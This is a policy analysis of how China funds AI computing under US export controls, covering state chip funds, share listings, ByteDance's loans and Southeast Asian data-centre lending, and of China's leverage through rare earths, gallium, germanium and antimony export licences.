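Export controls make computing more expensive for Chinese buyers, who need more of the weaker chips and more electricity to run them. The controls also bar Chinese buyers from some goods entirely, such as ASML's extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines. Funding can cover the extra expense fairly directly, but overcoming the bans takes much longer, if it is possible at all.

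Chip factories also need owners who can wait for a profit, because a new factory costs billions of dollars before its first sale and then loses money for years while its engineers learn to make enough working chips. American investors used to fund part of China's technology industry, but the US government has restricted that investment too.

### American limits on investment

The US Treasury's outbound investment rules took effect on 2 January 2025. Hogan Lovells' *New outbound investment legislation in the 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* says they ban some American investments in Chinese semiconductor, quantum computing and AI companies and require investors to report others. The ban covers companies that develop an AI model using more than 10^25 training operations, with a lower limit for some sensitive uses. Kimi K3's main training run probably used about 2 × 10^25, which would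 bar American funds from buying a private stake in its developer, Moonshot. DeepSeek V4 Pro's main run used just under 10^25.

Congress put the programme into law in the COINS Act, which Donald Trump signed on 18 December 2025. The act adds supercomputing and hypersonic systems to the list of technologies, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. Steptoe's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Outbound Investment Rules* lists new target countries, including Russia and Iran, where US sanctions already restricted most investment. The Treasury has until 13 March 2027 to write the new regulations, and the 2025 rules apply until then, according to Orrick's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Treasury Oversight of U.S. Outbound Investments* (2025).

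Enforcement may be limited. Congress authorised up to $150 million for the programme, but Skadden's *US Treasury’s ‘Reverse CFIUS’ Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (2026) reports that Treasury asked for less than $10 million and seven new staff. Skadden also finds that the act keeps most of the existing exceptions. These are important because they still let Americans buy shares that already trade on an exchange and generally leave ordinary bank loans outside the rules.

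It is unclear how much money the rules have kept out of China. American venture investment there had already fallen sharply before 2025, partly because Beijing had cracked down on its own technology companies.

### State funds

The largest single replacement is the third phase of China's national chip fund, known as the Big Fund. The government set up this phase in May 2024 with 344 billion yuan ($47 billion). The fund buys stakes in companies, which gives chipmakers cash they don't have to repay and an owner that can wait a decade for a profit. In June 2026 it became the third-largest shareholder of the chipmaker SMIC, according to *China's Big Fund becomes SMIC's third-largest shareholder after record buyout* (Cao, 2026).

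A separate national fund for AI companies started in January 2025 with about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion). Two months later the government announced a venture "guidance" fund, in which the state puts in some of the money to attract local governments and private investors. Officials hope it will raise about 1 trillion yuan ($138 billion) over 20 years, or about $7 billion a year, spread across many technologies.

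Beijing has also asked state companies and insurers for what it calls patient capital. In July 2026 the state insurer China Life agreed to provide almost all the money for a new 5-billion-yuan chip fund (Li, 2026, *China Life commits US$700M to semiconductor fund under Beijing's patient capital strategy*). A month earlier, a group led by ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's main maker of memory chips, had set up a 3.91-billion-yuan fund for long-term research. According to Anadolu Ajansı's *Çinli şirketler, çip sektöründe uzun vadeli yatırım için özel sermaye fonu kurdu*, an affiliate of CXMT holds 30% of the fund, a trust company 29.4%, a Shanghai government fund 20%, an Alibaba affiliate 10.2% and the toolmaker AMEC 7.7%.

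The two funds together are worth less than 3% of the Big Fund's third phase, so they hardly change the total. The CXMT fund is interesting mainly because a chipmaker, one of its equipment suppliers and a large buyer of computing hardware share the risk. The supply of high-bandwidth memory currently limits Huawei's output of AI chips.

### Share listings and foreign investors

Stock markets have been generous to Chinese AI companies. Five well-known ones went public within about five weeks.

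| Company | Business | Exchange | Date | Raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moore Threads | AI chips | Shanghai | December 2025 | $1.1 billion |
| MetaX | AI chips | Shanghai | December 2025 | $0.6 billion |
| Biren | AI chips | Hong Kong | January 2026 | $0.7 billion |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | AI models | Hong Kong | January 2026 | $0.6 billion |
| MiniMax | AI models | Hong Kong | January 2026 | $0.6 billion |

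Shares in Moore Threads closed their first day of trading at more than five times the offer price, so the company could probably have raised far more. CXMT, which has to fund factories as well as chip design, applied to raise 29.5 billion yuan (about $4.2 billion) in Shanghai, more than the combined total for the five companies in the table.

None of the three chip designers in the table owns an advanced factory. The money from their listings lets them hire engineers and design better processors, but they still have to compete with Huawei for production capacity in China, which is the harder problem.

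A listing also lets Americans invest legally, because of the exception for traded shares. Investors from other countries face fewer limits. Prosperity7, a fund owned by the Saudi oil company Aramco, joined a financing round of about $400 million for Z.ai in 2024, and the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority bought shares in MiniMax's listing. No reliable total exists for Gulf investment in Chinese AI, because private investors rarely disclose what they pay. Gulf governments also want American chips, which gives Washington some influence over them. G42, Abu Dhabi's main AI company, was seeking closer ties with American suppliers when it said in early 2024 that it had sold its Chinese holdings.

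### What the technology companies spend

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is the clearest evidence that the biggest Chinese companies are not short of money. In September 2026 it arranged a loan of $29.6 billion, about eight times what the five listings raised. Dina (2026) reports in *ByteDance raises $29.6bn, Asia’s second-biggest loan this year* that the company first asked for $20 billion and banks offered more than $30 billion. ByteDance agreed to pay 0.68 percentage points above the benchmark rate for dollar loans, down from 0.85 points on its previous loan. The difference saves it about $50 million a year on $29.6 billion.

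Two American banks, Citigroup and JPMorgan, coordinated the loan to ByteDance, but 15 Chinese banks pledged $18.9 billion, or 64% of the total, according to *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026). Even without the foreign lenders, ByteDance would have had nearly as much as it first asked for.

ByteDance is considering capital spending of up to $70 billion a year on AI infrastructure, Dina reports. Alibaba promised in February 2025 to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud computing and AI over three years, or roughly $18 billion a year. Tencent's capital spending was about $11 billion in 2024. Tencent had the money to spend more, but export controls limited the chips it could buy. In November 2025 it told investors that it would spend less than planned that year because it couldn't get enough AI chips.

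There is no good comparison of total Chinese and American spending on AI. The most consistent figures cover only private investment. Stanford University's AI Index puts this at $109 billion in the United States and $9 billion in China in 2024, a ratio of about 12 to 1. But these figures leave out state funds and the technology companies' own budgets, which pay for much of China's AI industry.

Capital spending by the largest companies gives a smaller ratio. At the start of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend roughly $650 billion that year. If ByteDance spent the full $70 billion, and Alibaba and Tencent kept to the figures above, the Chinese total would be about $100 billion, a ratio of about 6.5 to 1. However, the years don't match, and some of the spending on both sides isn't for AI. A fair comparison would count spending on AI chips and data centres in the same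 year by all companies headquartered in each country, including what they build or rent abroad.

### What a subsidy has to cover

Suppose a Chinese company wants the work of one Nvidia H100 but has to buy domestic chips. Garcia Herrero estimates that Huawei's Ascend 950DT and Cambricon's Siyuan 590 perform 55% to 75% below an H100. The company therefore needs between 2.2 chips (1 ÷ 0.45) and 4 chips (1 ÷ 0.25). The subsidy that leaves it no worse off is

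subsidy = n × P + E − N,

where n is the number of domestic chips, P the price of each, E the cost of the extra electricity, and N the price of the Nvidia chip.

Megaspeed paid an average of about $34,000 per Nvidia chip, which can stand in for N. Huawei's Horinger data centre uses about 2.1 kilowatts to do the work of one H100, while an H100 in a server draws about 1.25 kilowatts. The extra 0.85 kilowatts adds up to about 37,000 kilowatt-hours over five years. At an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, E, the cost of this extra electricity, is about $3,000.

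The price of the domestic chips is the weak point, because Chinese chipmakers seldom publish one. With an assumed price of $16,000, the results are:

- 2.2 chips: $35,200 + $3,000 − $34,000 = $4,200
- 4 chips: $64,000 + $3,000 − $34,000 = $33,000

The company would need no subsidy if the domestic chips cost less than about $14,100 each in the better case, or $7,750 in the worse case.

The true subsidy may be larger than these figures, because Megaspeed's average probably includes chips newer and more expensive than the H100. Extra networking and rewriting software would also add to it. But the subsidy could be smaller, because a Chinese buyer can't simply order an H100 at the normal price, and a smuggled one may cost much more.

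Local governments already pay part of this cost. In 2025 Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia reportedly offered to cut electricity bills by up to half for data centres that use domestic chips. In the example, halving the domestic chips' electricity bill would save about $3,700 over five years. That is nearly the whole subsidy if 2.2 chips are enough, but only a ninth if the company needs four.

Cities also issue computing vouchers, which cover part of a start-up's bill for renting computing from an approved data centre. In July 2025, Shanghai announced vouchers worth 600 million yuan (about $84 million). That would rent about 4,800 chips for a year at $2 per chip per hour, the price DeepSeek assumed for its H800s. The vouchers can help many small companies get started, but they won't pay for a frontier training programme.

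China could afford the subsidy on a national scale. Replacing the 1 million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies may rent abroad would require a subsidy of $4 billion to $33 billion in this example, less than half of what ByteDance alone is considering spending in a year. Making the chips would be harder, because it would take three to seven years at Huawei's estimated 2026 output of 140,000 to 360,000 H100-equivalents.

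### The loans behind Southeast Asian data centres

Renting abroad avoids that wait, and until November 2026 it also let Chinese companies use other people's capital instead of buying the chips and paying for the building up front. In a typical project, the owner of the data centre borrows to build it, and a "neocloud", a company that buys chips and rents them out, borrows to fill it with Nvidia servers. Both count on rent from a tenant such as ByteDance to repay their loans.

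American cloud companies need this arrangement less. By Garcia Herrero's count, companies that use their own data centres built 48% of the operating capacity in the United States, but only 16% in Southeast Asia. Landlords own the rest of Southeast Asia's capacity and rely mainly on bank loans. She puts syndicated loans (those shared by several banks) for the region's data centres at $48 billion since 2023. Southeast Asian banks provided 31%, European banks 19% and Chinese banks 12%.

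Nobody knows how much of this paid for Chinese use. Garcia Herrero estimates in her base case that 32% of capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia has a Chinese owner or tenant. If every unknown tenant were Chinese, the share would be 63%. She found only $3.6 billion in loans from Chinese and Southeast Asian banks to projects that earn more than 80% of their revenue from China-linked business. She says the figure is small because the data are scarce.

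US private equity firms own four of the ten largest data centre operators in the region. Bain Capital owns Bridge Data Centres, which serves ByteDance and once supplied Megaspeed. US outbound investment rules don't stop such deals, because the rules cover investment in Chinese companies, and a Malaysian data centre with a Chinese tenant usually doesn't count as one.

Garcia Herrero cites an Institute for Progress estimate that rented chips make up 23% of China's compute in 2026, well below the three-eighths that other figures imply. She finds that two-thirds of the rented chips are in Southeast Asia. On those numbers, the region's lenders finance about 15% of the compute available to Chinese companies.

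### What lenders did after the November 2026 rule

In October, Bridge was trying to increase its planned loan from $2.8 billion to $6.6 billion, according to The Business Times' *Bain's Bridge Data Centres seeks to upsize loan to US$6.6 billion* (2026). BIS announced the new rule on 16 November, and within two days bankers had stopped work on a $480 million loan to Aolani, a Singapore neocloud that wanted to buy Nvidia chips for ByteDance to use in Malaysia. The Business Times' *Banks pause US$480 million chip loan tied to China's ByteDance* (2026) reports that five lenders discussed pulling out or not joining.

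*US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Bloomberg count of four delayed loans worth $7.8 billion, including those to Bridge and Aolani. One bank turned down a $372 million loan for Digital Halo, whose Malaysian data centre serves Alibaba. A private credit fund also withdrew from a $300 million loan in Thailand, according to the Chinese financial site CFi.CN. Citigroup and JPMorgan added a clause to the Bridge loan that makes Bridge responsible for complying with US export controls. If Bridge broke the rules, its lenders could declare a default.

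Lenders' caution also affects borrowers with no obvious Chinese tenant. AsiaOne's *New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a loan of up to $3.1 billion to Zankore, an Indonesian neocloud that Nvidia is helping to develop. Zankore signed the agreement in September but has not drawn on the loan, and the lead banks' effort to bring in other lenders has stalled. Lenders also want to know whether PaleBlueDot, a Californian neocloud, needs a licence for a site in South Korea meant for Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media company. Xiaohongshu might fall under the rule's exemption if it used the chips only to recommend posts, but a lender would have to be sure that it would limit itself to that use for the life of the loan.

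A lawyer told Reuters that lenders may now require proof of a US licence before a borrower can draw money to buy chips. That would greatly help BIS at no cost to the agency, because banks would check tenants and their owners before the chips shipped. Banks have a strong motive to check carefully, since they lose money if BIS cuts off the tenant.

None of the four loans in Bloomberg's count had been reported cancelled by late November. Reuters quotes bankers and analysts who say lenders aren't abandoning the sector. Data centre borrowers in Asia and the Pacific raised $36.9 billion in 2026 up to 2 December, 45% more than in 2025, though they raised nearly all of it before the rule. The large international and Singaporean banks reviewing these clients can wait, since CFi.CN puts data centres at a low single-digit percentage of their lending.

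The rule may not be the only cause of the slowdown. A fall in AI shares had already made some lenders nervous, according to The Business Times' *‘Data centre financing may hit the brakes’* (2026). EconoTimes' *La Caisse in Advanced Talks for Stake in Bain's Bridge Data Centres* reports that some bidders for a stake in Bridge valued the company at $4 billion, below the $5 billion Bain wanted, and links the sale to wider worries about AI spending.

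Chinese banks could replace most of the Western lenders, as their share of the ByteDance loan shows, and Garcia Herrero expects them to offer cheaper loans in yuan. But a data centre financed by a Chinese bank needs the same US licence for its chips. The freeze will therefore matter most if BIS grants many licences but lenders stay cautious. Analysts at S&P Global Ratings wrote in November that operators and lenders would probably remain careful even if Washington reversed the rule.

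### Whether money can buy what is not for sale

Defenders of the controls argue that Chinese funding can't do much while ASML is barred from selling China its best machines and foreign companies are barred from selling it the best memory. Tencent's unspent budget supports this argument. So does the record of the Big Fund, which has invested since 2014 without giving China a commercial replacement for ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines. Some of China's chip money has been lost. Hongxin Semiconductor, a Wuhan company that planned a factory worth about 128 billion yuan, collapsed without producing a chip.

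The counterargument is that such substitutes take decades to develop, and China has started developing them. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine that could generate the light but hadn't yet made working chips. The government aimed to make them in 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML took nearly two decades to get from its first prototype to commercial production, but the Chinese engineers know that the method works and reportedly include former ASML employees.

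Memory better supports the optimists' case, because Chinese companies already make it in volume. Money and time seem to help there, at least with quantity, since Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead over Huawei in memory to shrink a great deal by 2028. But Epoch AI still expects Huawei's total output that year to be only about 1% of Nvidia's.

Critics of state funding are probably right about this decade but may not be about the next. Rhodium Group's scenarios for 2030 differ widely depending on how fast Chinese chip production grows.

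Beijing's targets don't show which path China is on. *China prioritizes full-chain semiconductor push in new five-year plan* (Chi, 2026) reports that the government's September plan for electronics manufacturing puts chips first and calls for industry revenue of more than 30 trillion yuan by 2030. That requires growth of about 8% a year, well below the 18.5% recorded in the first half of 2026. The industry could meet the target with phones and simpler chips, without any additional AI processors.

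Three production figures would be more informative:

- the number of working AI processors that Chinese factories make each month, and the share they have to throw away
- the amount of high-bandwidth memory that Chinese companies make, counted separately from stockpiles and smuggled supplies
- the number of chips that factories sell after printing their finest layers on Chinese lithography machines

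The lithography figure is the best test of the reply. A rise in output from imported machines would show that China made good purchases before the rules tightened, and those machines still need foreign parts and servicing. If Huawei's output reached 5% of Nvidia's in 2028 using Chinese-made memory, state-funded production would have far exceeded Epoch AI's forecast. If it stayed near 1% while the Big Fund kept spending, production would be limited by what China can buy with the money.

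## China's hold on rare earths and chip minerals

The United States also depends on Chinese goods that it can't quickly replace, even by spending more. China makes most of the strong magnets the United States uses and supplies several metals that the American electronics and aircraft industries need. The Chinese government can block exports of both.

### Mining, refining and magnets

Despite their name, rare earths are fairly common in the Earth's crust, but they are hard to separate. They occur together in the same ores and are so chemically similar that a refinery has to repeat the same extraction step many times to isolate one. Other plants then turn the purified oxide into metal, the metal into an alloy and the alloy into magnets.

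China's share of the rare earth industry rises from mining to refining to magnet production. For the four rare earths that matter most for magnets, the International Energy Agency (IEA), in *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront*, puts China's 2024 share at 60% of mining, 91% of refining and 94% of magnet production. Its share of magnet production was about half in 2005. *Rare Earths*, Johnston's (2026) summary for the US Geological Survey, counts nearly all rare earths and puts China's share of mining in 2025 at 69%, or 270,000 of 390,000 tonnes. China has only about half of the world's known reserves, so its hold depends more on factories and experience than on deposits.

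The United States is the second-largest miner of rare earths, mainly because of the Mountain Pass mine in California. The country mined 51,000 tonnes in 2025 but refined only 8,900, a third of what American industry used.

### Where the minerals go

Magnets account for about 95% of rare earth consumption by value. The strongest ones contain neodymium and praseodymium, and manufacturers add a little dysprosium or terbium to those that work at high temperatures. An electric car's motor needs 1 to 2 kilograms of magnets. Missiles and aircraft use similar magnets, as do the fans and hard drives in data centres and the motors that position silicon wafers in chipmaking machines.

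Dysprosium and terbium are heavy rare earths, which are scarcer than light ones such as neodymium. Yttrium usually counts as one too, but it is used instead in lasers, the coatings that keep jet engines from melting, and the linings of the chambers where chipmakers etch wafers. China and Myanmar together mine 83% of the world's heavy rare earths, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy's *Chinese Customs Data Reveal Deeper US Dependence on Chinese Rare Earths*.

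Beijing restricts gallium, germanium and antimony in much the same way as rare earths, though they aren't rare earths. China produces 99% of the world's raw gallium (Schnebele, *Gallium*, 2026). Manufacturers use gallium in radio and radar chips and in some of the lasers that carry data between servers. Germanium's main uses in the US are fibre-optic cable and infrared lenses, followed by semiconductors and solar cells for satellites (Tolcin, *Germanium*, 2026). Antimony goes mostly into flame retardants, ammunition and lead-acid batteries. China mines only about 36% of the world's antimony (Klochko, *Antimony*, 2026).

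An AI processor consists mainly of silicon and contains very little of these materials. The chip industry needs them for its machines and networks, but in small amounts that it can easily afford. American companies imported about $15 million of gallium metal in 2025, which is what 440 Nvidia chips would cost at the price Megaspeed paid.

Carmakers and the defence industry are much more exposed. The IEA estimates that a complete cut-off of Chinese rare earths would put $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China at risk, including over $3 trillion of car production. Cars, other transport and electronics account for almost 85% of the total, according to *Study*, a summary by the National Association of Manufacturers. That leaves about $1 trillion for everything else, including weapons and data centres. These figures count the full value of products that contain rare earths, so the real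 losses would probably be much smaller. They also understate the military problem, since a jet engine is useless without its yttrium coating, regardless of its price.

### How China's licences work

China's export control law dates from 2020. The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) lists controlled items, and anyone exporting one must apply for a licence and declare who will use the item and for what. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Rocks vs. Chips* (2025), officials also used the early licences to measure how much of each mineral was leaving China and how it affected industry. The law also lets Beijing retaliate against countries that it thinks abuse their own export controls, and act against violations outside China.

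In December 2024 MOFCOM used these powers to ban exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. The April 2025 controls instead require a licence for exports to any country. They cover seven rare earths (samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium) and magnets that contain dysprosium or terbium. Neodymium is not on the list, but heat-resistant magnets for cars usually need a licence anyway because they contain a small amount of dysprosium.

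In October 2025 MOFCOM added five more rare earths, along with equipment and technology for processing them, and extended its reach to goods made abroad. A foreign company would have needed a Chinese licence to export parts if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value, or if it had used Chinese rare earth technology to make them. MOFCOM said it would generally refuse applications for military users. It would review case by case any application connected with:

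- logic chips of 14 nanometres or finer
- memory chips with 256 or more layers
- the machines and materials for making these chips
- AI with potential military uses

These categories are the part of the system aimed most directly at AI chips, and they cover both TSMC's work for Nvidia and ASML's lithography machines. They have not had a real test because Beijing suspended the October measures under the trade truce and has extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The April controls remain in force, though MOFCOM has begun giving selected exporters general licences, which cover repeated shipments. The ban on gallium, germanium and antimony is also suspended, but Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) notes that sales to American military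 users remain illegal.

In *Rare Earth Export Restrictions One Year Later*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes the October measure as a foreign direct product rule. The comparison fits the clause on technology, because technology also triggers the American rule. The 0.1% clause is closer to another American rule, which controls foreign goods by their share of American content, usually starting at 25%. Under the Chinese clause, $1 of rare earths in a $1,000 part would have been enough to bring the part under the controls.

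China's rules would be harder to enforce than those of the US. BIS can work through a handful of companies such as TSMC and ASML, while MOFCOM would have to trace small amounts of metal through alloy, magnet and motor makers in dozens of countries. The Carnegie Endowment thought in early 2025 that MOFCOM probably couldn't do this in practice. But MOFCOM can punish a foreign company without inspecting its factory, by refusing its next licence. In February 2026 it blacklisted 20 Japanese companies.

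### What the restrictions did to supply

Exports of the seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them fell sharply in April and May 2025. Within weeks, carmakers in the United States, Europe and Japan were running short, and some cut production or temporarily closed factories. Shipments recovered unevenly after MOFCOM granted licences. CSIS finds that in November 2025 China sent 60% more magnets to Europe than a year earlier and 11% fewer to the United States. The Center on Global Energy Policy estimates that deliveries to the United States fell 22% over the twelve months to April 2026.

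Most of the damage came from carmakers being unable to get magnets, not from higher prices. By spring 2026 dysprosium and terbium cost about five times as much in Europe as in China, but carmakers could have afforded that. Rare earths make up less than 1% of a car's value, and the IEA calculates that tripling their price would add only 0.1% to the cost of a car.

Yttrium supplies suffered most. Chinese exports to the United States fell 95%, from 333 tonnes in the eight months before the controls to 17 tonnes between April and December 2025. Jackson, Lampert and colleagues reported for Reuters that the European price reached $270 a kilogram in late 2025, while Chinese buyers paid about $7. Reuters' *Yttrium Prices Jump 69-Fold As US Aerospace, Semiconductor Firms Suffer Shortage* (2026) reported in February that two suppliers had begun turning away some clients. Exports of yttrium oxide began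 to recover only in March.

Some chipmakers also ran short of scandium. Dylan Patel, head of SemiAnalysis, told Reuters that American chip manufacturers had enough for a few months rather than years, according to the financial site Longport. The shortage he described threatened chips for 5G phones and networks, not AI processors.

The ban on gallium, germanium and antimony affected American supply less than its wording suggests. American imports of gallium metal more than doubled in 2025, to 25,000 kilograms, although the ban lasted until November and the average price rose about 30%. China makes nearly all raw gallium, so traders in other countries probably resold much of the imported metal. Imports of antimony oxide rose about 60%, while the price of antimony more than doubled.

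Germanium was harder to replace because China also sold less of it to everyone else. China's exports of germanium metal fell from about 36,700 kilograms in the first nine months of 2023 to 7,500 in the same months of 2025. American imports of the metal fell by two-thirds in 2025, but total American germanium imports fell by only a quarter because companies bought more germanium dioxide, much of it from Canada.

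An export ban on a single country is easy to evade as long as other countries can buy plenty of the minerals and resell them. Beijing can exert more pressure by limiting total exports, but this also hurts countries it has no quarrel with.

### Stockpiles and substitutes

Stockpiles are the fastest protection, and rare earths are cheap to store. The IEA estimates that all countries outside China could keep a year's worth of their exposed magnet rare earth imports for about $200 million in net operating costs. Hyundai and its affiliate Kia already hold about a year's supply for their electric and hybrid cars, according to *The Burn and the Choke* (Camba, 2026).

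The American government has much less. Its plan for fiscal 2025 allowed it to buy up to 450 tonnes of magnet material. The Chinese news site 观察者网 (Guancha), summarising a July Reuters report, puts American magnet demand in 2025 at an estimated 48,000 tonnes. At that rate, 450 tonnes would last about three and a half days, though the military alone needs far less than the whole economy. In February 2026 the Trump administration started Project Vault, a $12 billion stockpile meant to protect manufacturers against China. Officials admitted that it would at first have to buy minerals from around the world, including China, so Beijing could slow the filling of the stockpile.

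Because the United States also imports magnets inside finished goods, China would find it harder to isolate but could more easily hurt it by accident. China shipped it about 6,800 tonnes of magnets a year between January 2023 and April 2026. If the 48,000-tonne estimate is right, most of the rest arrived inside cars, appliances and electronics, many of them from Mexico, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Beijing can't easily stop those magnets from reaching American customers without also cutting off the countries that assemble the goods, though the October rule would have given it a way to try.

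Substitutes exist for some uses. Organic compounds can replace antimony in flame retardants, and a special glass can replace germanium in some infrared lenses. But many military radar and radio chips have no effective alternative to gallium, and the substitutes for yttrium make weaker ceramics, according to Johnston's *Yttrium* (2026). Using less of a mineral is often easier than replacing it. Japan cut its total demand for rare earths by 30% after China restricted exports in 2010. Manufacturers can save dysprosium by concentrating it where the magnet needs it most, but only one company outside China makes the equipment, which reportedly costs more than ten times as much as the Chinese version.

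### New mines and factories

The American government has committed over $7.3 billion to new rare earth supply since Trump's return to office, by CSIS's count. Its largest partner is MP Materials, which owns Mountain Pass. The Pentagon bought $400 million of the company's shares in July 2025 and guaranteed it $110 a kilogram for neodymium-praseodymium for ten years. The average market price that year was $69. New refineries outside China have operating costs about 50% higher, so Chinese producers could undercut them without such a guarantee.

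The table lists the nearest new sources of each material. The dates for gallium and antimony are rough estimates based on the state of the projects.

| Material | US position in 2025 | Nearest new supply | When it could matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neodymium, praseodymium | Refined some, made few magnets | MP Materials' second magnet plant | 2028 |
| Dysprosium, terbium | No sustained commercial output | Lynas in Malaysia, MP Materials, Ucore | 2027–2030 for defence, later for cars |
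| Yttrium | No fully commercial refining | Pela Ema mine in Brazil | No date for a separation plant |
| Gallium | No raw production since 1987 | Idle plants abroad, recovery from industrial waste | Late 2020s |
| Germanium | Mined in Alaska, recycled | Refining in Canada | Already, in part |
| Antimony | Mining began in Montana | New mine in Idaho | Late 2020s |

In May 2025, the Australian company Lynas became the first company outside China to make commercial quantities of dysprosium oxide. American progress has been slower. *Rare Earths (Heavy)* (Johnston, 2026) finds that several American companies made small amounts of heavy rare earths that year, but none did so steadily on a commercial scale. The refining company Ucore planned to start production in 2025 but now expects partial production in 2027 at the earliest. USA Rare Earth is developing a mine in Texas and a magnet factory in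 Oklahoma, and has agreed to buy the Pela Ema mine for $2.8 billion. The company spent more than five years on its refining plans before switching to solvent extraction, the industry's standard method.

Gallium should be among the easier materials to source outside China. Schnebele estimates that countries such as Germany, Kazakhstan and South Korea still have plants that could produce about 100,000 kilograms a year, five times American consumption. The plants are idle, so someone would have to pay to restart them and promise to buy their output even if Chinese gallium became cheap again.

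Rare earth companies also have trouble finding buyers. From 1 January 2027, American defence contractors may not buy magnets that contain Chinese rare earths, but Washington often granted waivers in the past. Nick Myers, who runs the refining start-up Phoenix Tailings, argues that contractors will never stop buying from China if the waivers continue. In July Trump made waivers harder to get, but the new factories can't yet supply everyone who would lose a waiver.

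Supply outside China will grow gradually. S&P Global (2026) projects that China's share of rare earth production will fall to about 63% by 2030. Further along the supply chain, the IEA expects today's plants outside China, even with their planned expansions, to meet only a quarter of non-Chinese demand for refined rare earths in 2035 and well under a fifth for magnets. It estimates that closing the gap would cost about $60 billion over ten years.

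### The ten-month claim

On 17 November 2026 Trump told reporters in Manila that the United States would soon match China in rare earths. *Quad's big critical minerals push* (Hilotin, 2026) quotes him as saying, "We're going to catch them within 10 months, they say," which would mean by September 2027.

The claim is clearly wrong about mining. American output grew by 12% in 2025, but it would have to grow more than fivefold to match China's 270,000 tonnes. At 12% a year, that would take until about 2040 if Chinese output stayed the same.

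Trump also said that America would have everything it needs within ten months, according to 观察者网's *特朗普声称：美稀土产量将在10个月内追平中国* (2026). This goal is more reasonable. American refining doubled in 2025, and two more years of such growth would take it past the 27,000 tonnes that American industry used that year.

But total tonnage doesn't show which elements are missing. Yttrium makes up only about 0.12% of the rare earths in Mountain Pass ore. If MP Materials recovered all of it, a year's mining would yield about 61 tonnes, a fifth of American consumption in 2025. American companies also expect to have capacity for only 5,000 tonnes of magnets a year by the end of 2026, about a tenth of estimated demand, and a factory usually needs months of testing before customers accept its magnets. The United States may be able to meet some of its most urgent military needs by September 2027, but not the needs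 of its car industry.

### How the two chokepoints compare

Camba argues that American chip controls will outlast China's mineral controls because the chip controls are more precise, harder to replace and less likely to lose their effect through use.

Camba is less convincing on precision. BIS can choose exactly which chips to restrict, but MOFCOM can be just as selective about which customers get magnets, and the difference between European and American deliveries in November 2025 suggests that it may be. Camba also argues that mineral restrictions raise prices for China's own manufacturers, citing a 40% rise in neodymium-praseodymium in August 2025. The evidence suggests the opposite for the elements whose export Beijing actually controls. Chinese buyers pay a fifth of the European price for dysprosium, because material that can't leave the country stays available at home. China mainly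 loses export sales.

Mineral controls also act much faster than chip controls. Carmakers were closing factories within weeks of the April restrictions. A Chinese lab that loses access to new Nvidia chips can keep using its existing chips for years, and the loss may show up only in its next model or the one after.

Camba's case is strongest on how hard each side's supplies are to replace. Refiners outside China already know how to separate rare earths, and a kilogram of Malaysian dysprosium is as useful as a kilogram from China and will remain so in 2035. Chinese chipmakers, by contrast, have to match a product that improves every year. The IEA thinks $60 billion would pay for a full alternative magnet supply. China put not much less than that into the latest phase of its Big Fund, which hasn't replaced ASML's best machines.

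After China's 2010 restrictions, Japan invested in Lynas and other foreign suppliers and cut its own demand, but it still relies on China for about 70% of its rare earth supply chain. Once a crisis passes and Chinese material is cheap again, companies have little reason to pay more for an alternative. China's restrictions have sped up investment elsewhere, but that investment will weaken China's hold on rare earths only if governments keep supporting it through years of normal trade.

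American controls also encourage China to develop substitutes for American chips, as Huawei's protected home market shows. And China gets around the controls more than Camba assumed in January 2026. He relied on an estimate that smuggled chips made up 6% to 10% of China's AI computing capacity, but more recent estimates put smuggled and rented chips together at almost half.

China probably has the stronger position in a confrontation that lasts a few months. Over ten years, the advantage should shift to the United States if it builds the refineries and magnet factories and keeps China from making or acquiring competitive chips in the meantime. Minerals still give Beijing leverage, even if it is temporary, because the United States has to get through the short term before it can benefit from that shift.

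### Figures that would show a weaker hold

The gap between prices inside and outside China is a better measure of the country's hold on rare earths than mine output or announced investments, because mining was never the main bottleneck and many projects fail. If non-Chinese refineries cost about 50% more to run, a European price for dysprosium around one and a half times the Chinese one would suggest that buyers have a real alternative, whereas a price five times as high means that they don't.

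The most useful number for heavy rare earths is quarterly deliveries, in tonnes, of separated dysprosium, terbium and yttrium from plants outside China. The United States imported only about 100 tonnes of heavy rare earth compounds and metals in 2025, excluding yttrium, so a plant that steadily made even a few dozen tonnes would help a great deal. For magnets, analysts should count only those that customers have approved and that contain no Chinese metal, since a factory in Texas that buys its alloy from China still depends on Chinese supply.

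Another measure is the number of waivers that defence contractors request after 1 January 2027. If requests fall while weapons production holds steady, the new supply is working. The best evidence would come from another sharp drop in Chinese exports. After the last one, in 2025, factories closed within weeks. If factories stayed open for six months next time without emptying their stockpiles, China would have lost much of its hold.

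## What mineral restrictions have won from Washington

Minerals give China the most leverage in confrontations that last a few months, and there have been several since 2023. In two of them, both in 2025, Washington dropped a technology restriction soon after China limited mineral supplies. These two cases are the main evidence that China can use minerals to make Washington loosen its chip controls. The table lists the confrontations.

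| Period | US move | Chinese move | Effect on US technology controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 to December 2024 | Wider controls on chips, tools and memory | Licences for gallium, germanium and antimony, then a ban on sales to the US | None relaxed |
| April to July 2025 | Tariffs, then a licence requirement for the H20 | Licences for seven rare earths | H20 sales resumed |
| September to November 2025 | Rule on subsidiaries of listed companies | October rare earth controls | Subsidiaries rule suspended |
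| December 2025 | Approval of H200 sales | No new mineral measure | H200 ban relaxed |
| June 2026 | Pentagon blacklist of more Chinese companies | Export ban on ten US companies | No known change |
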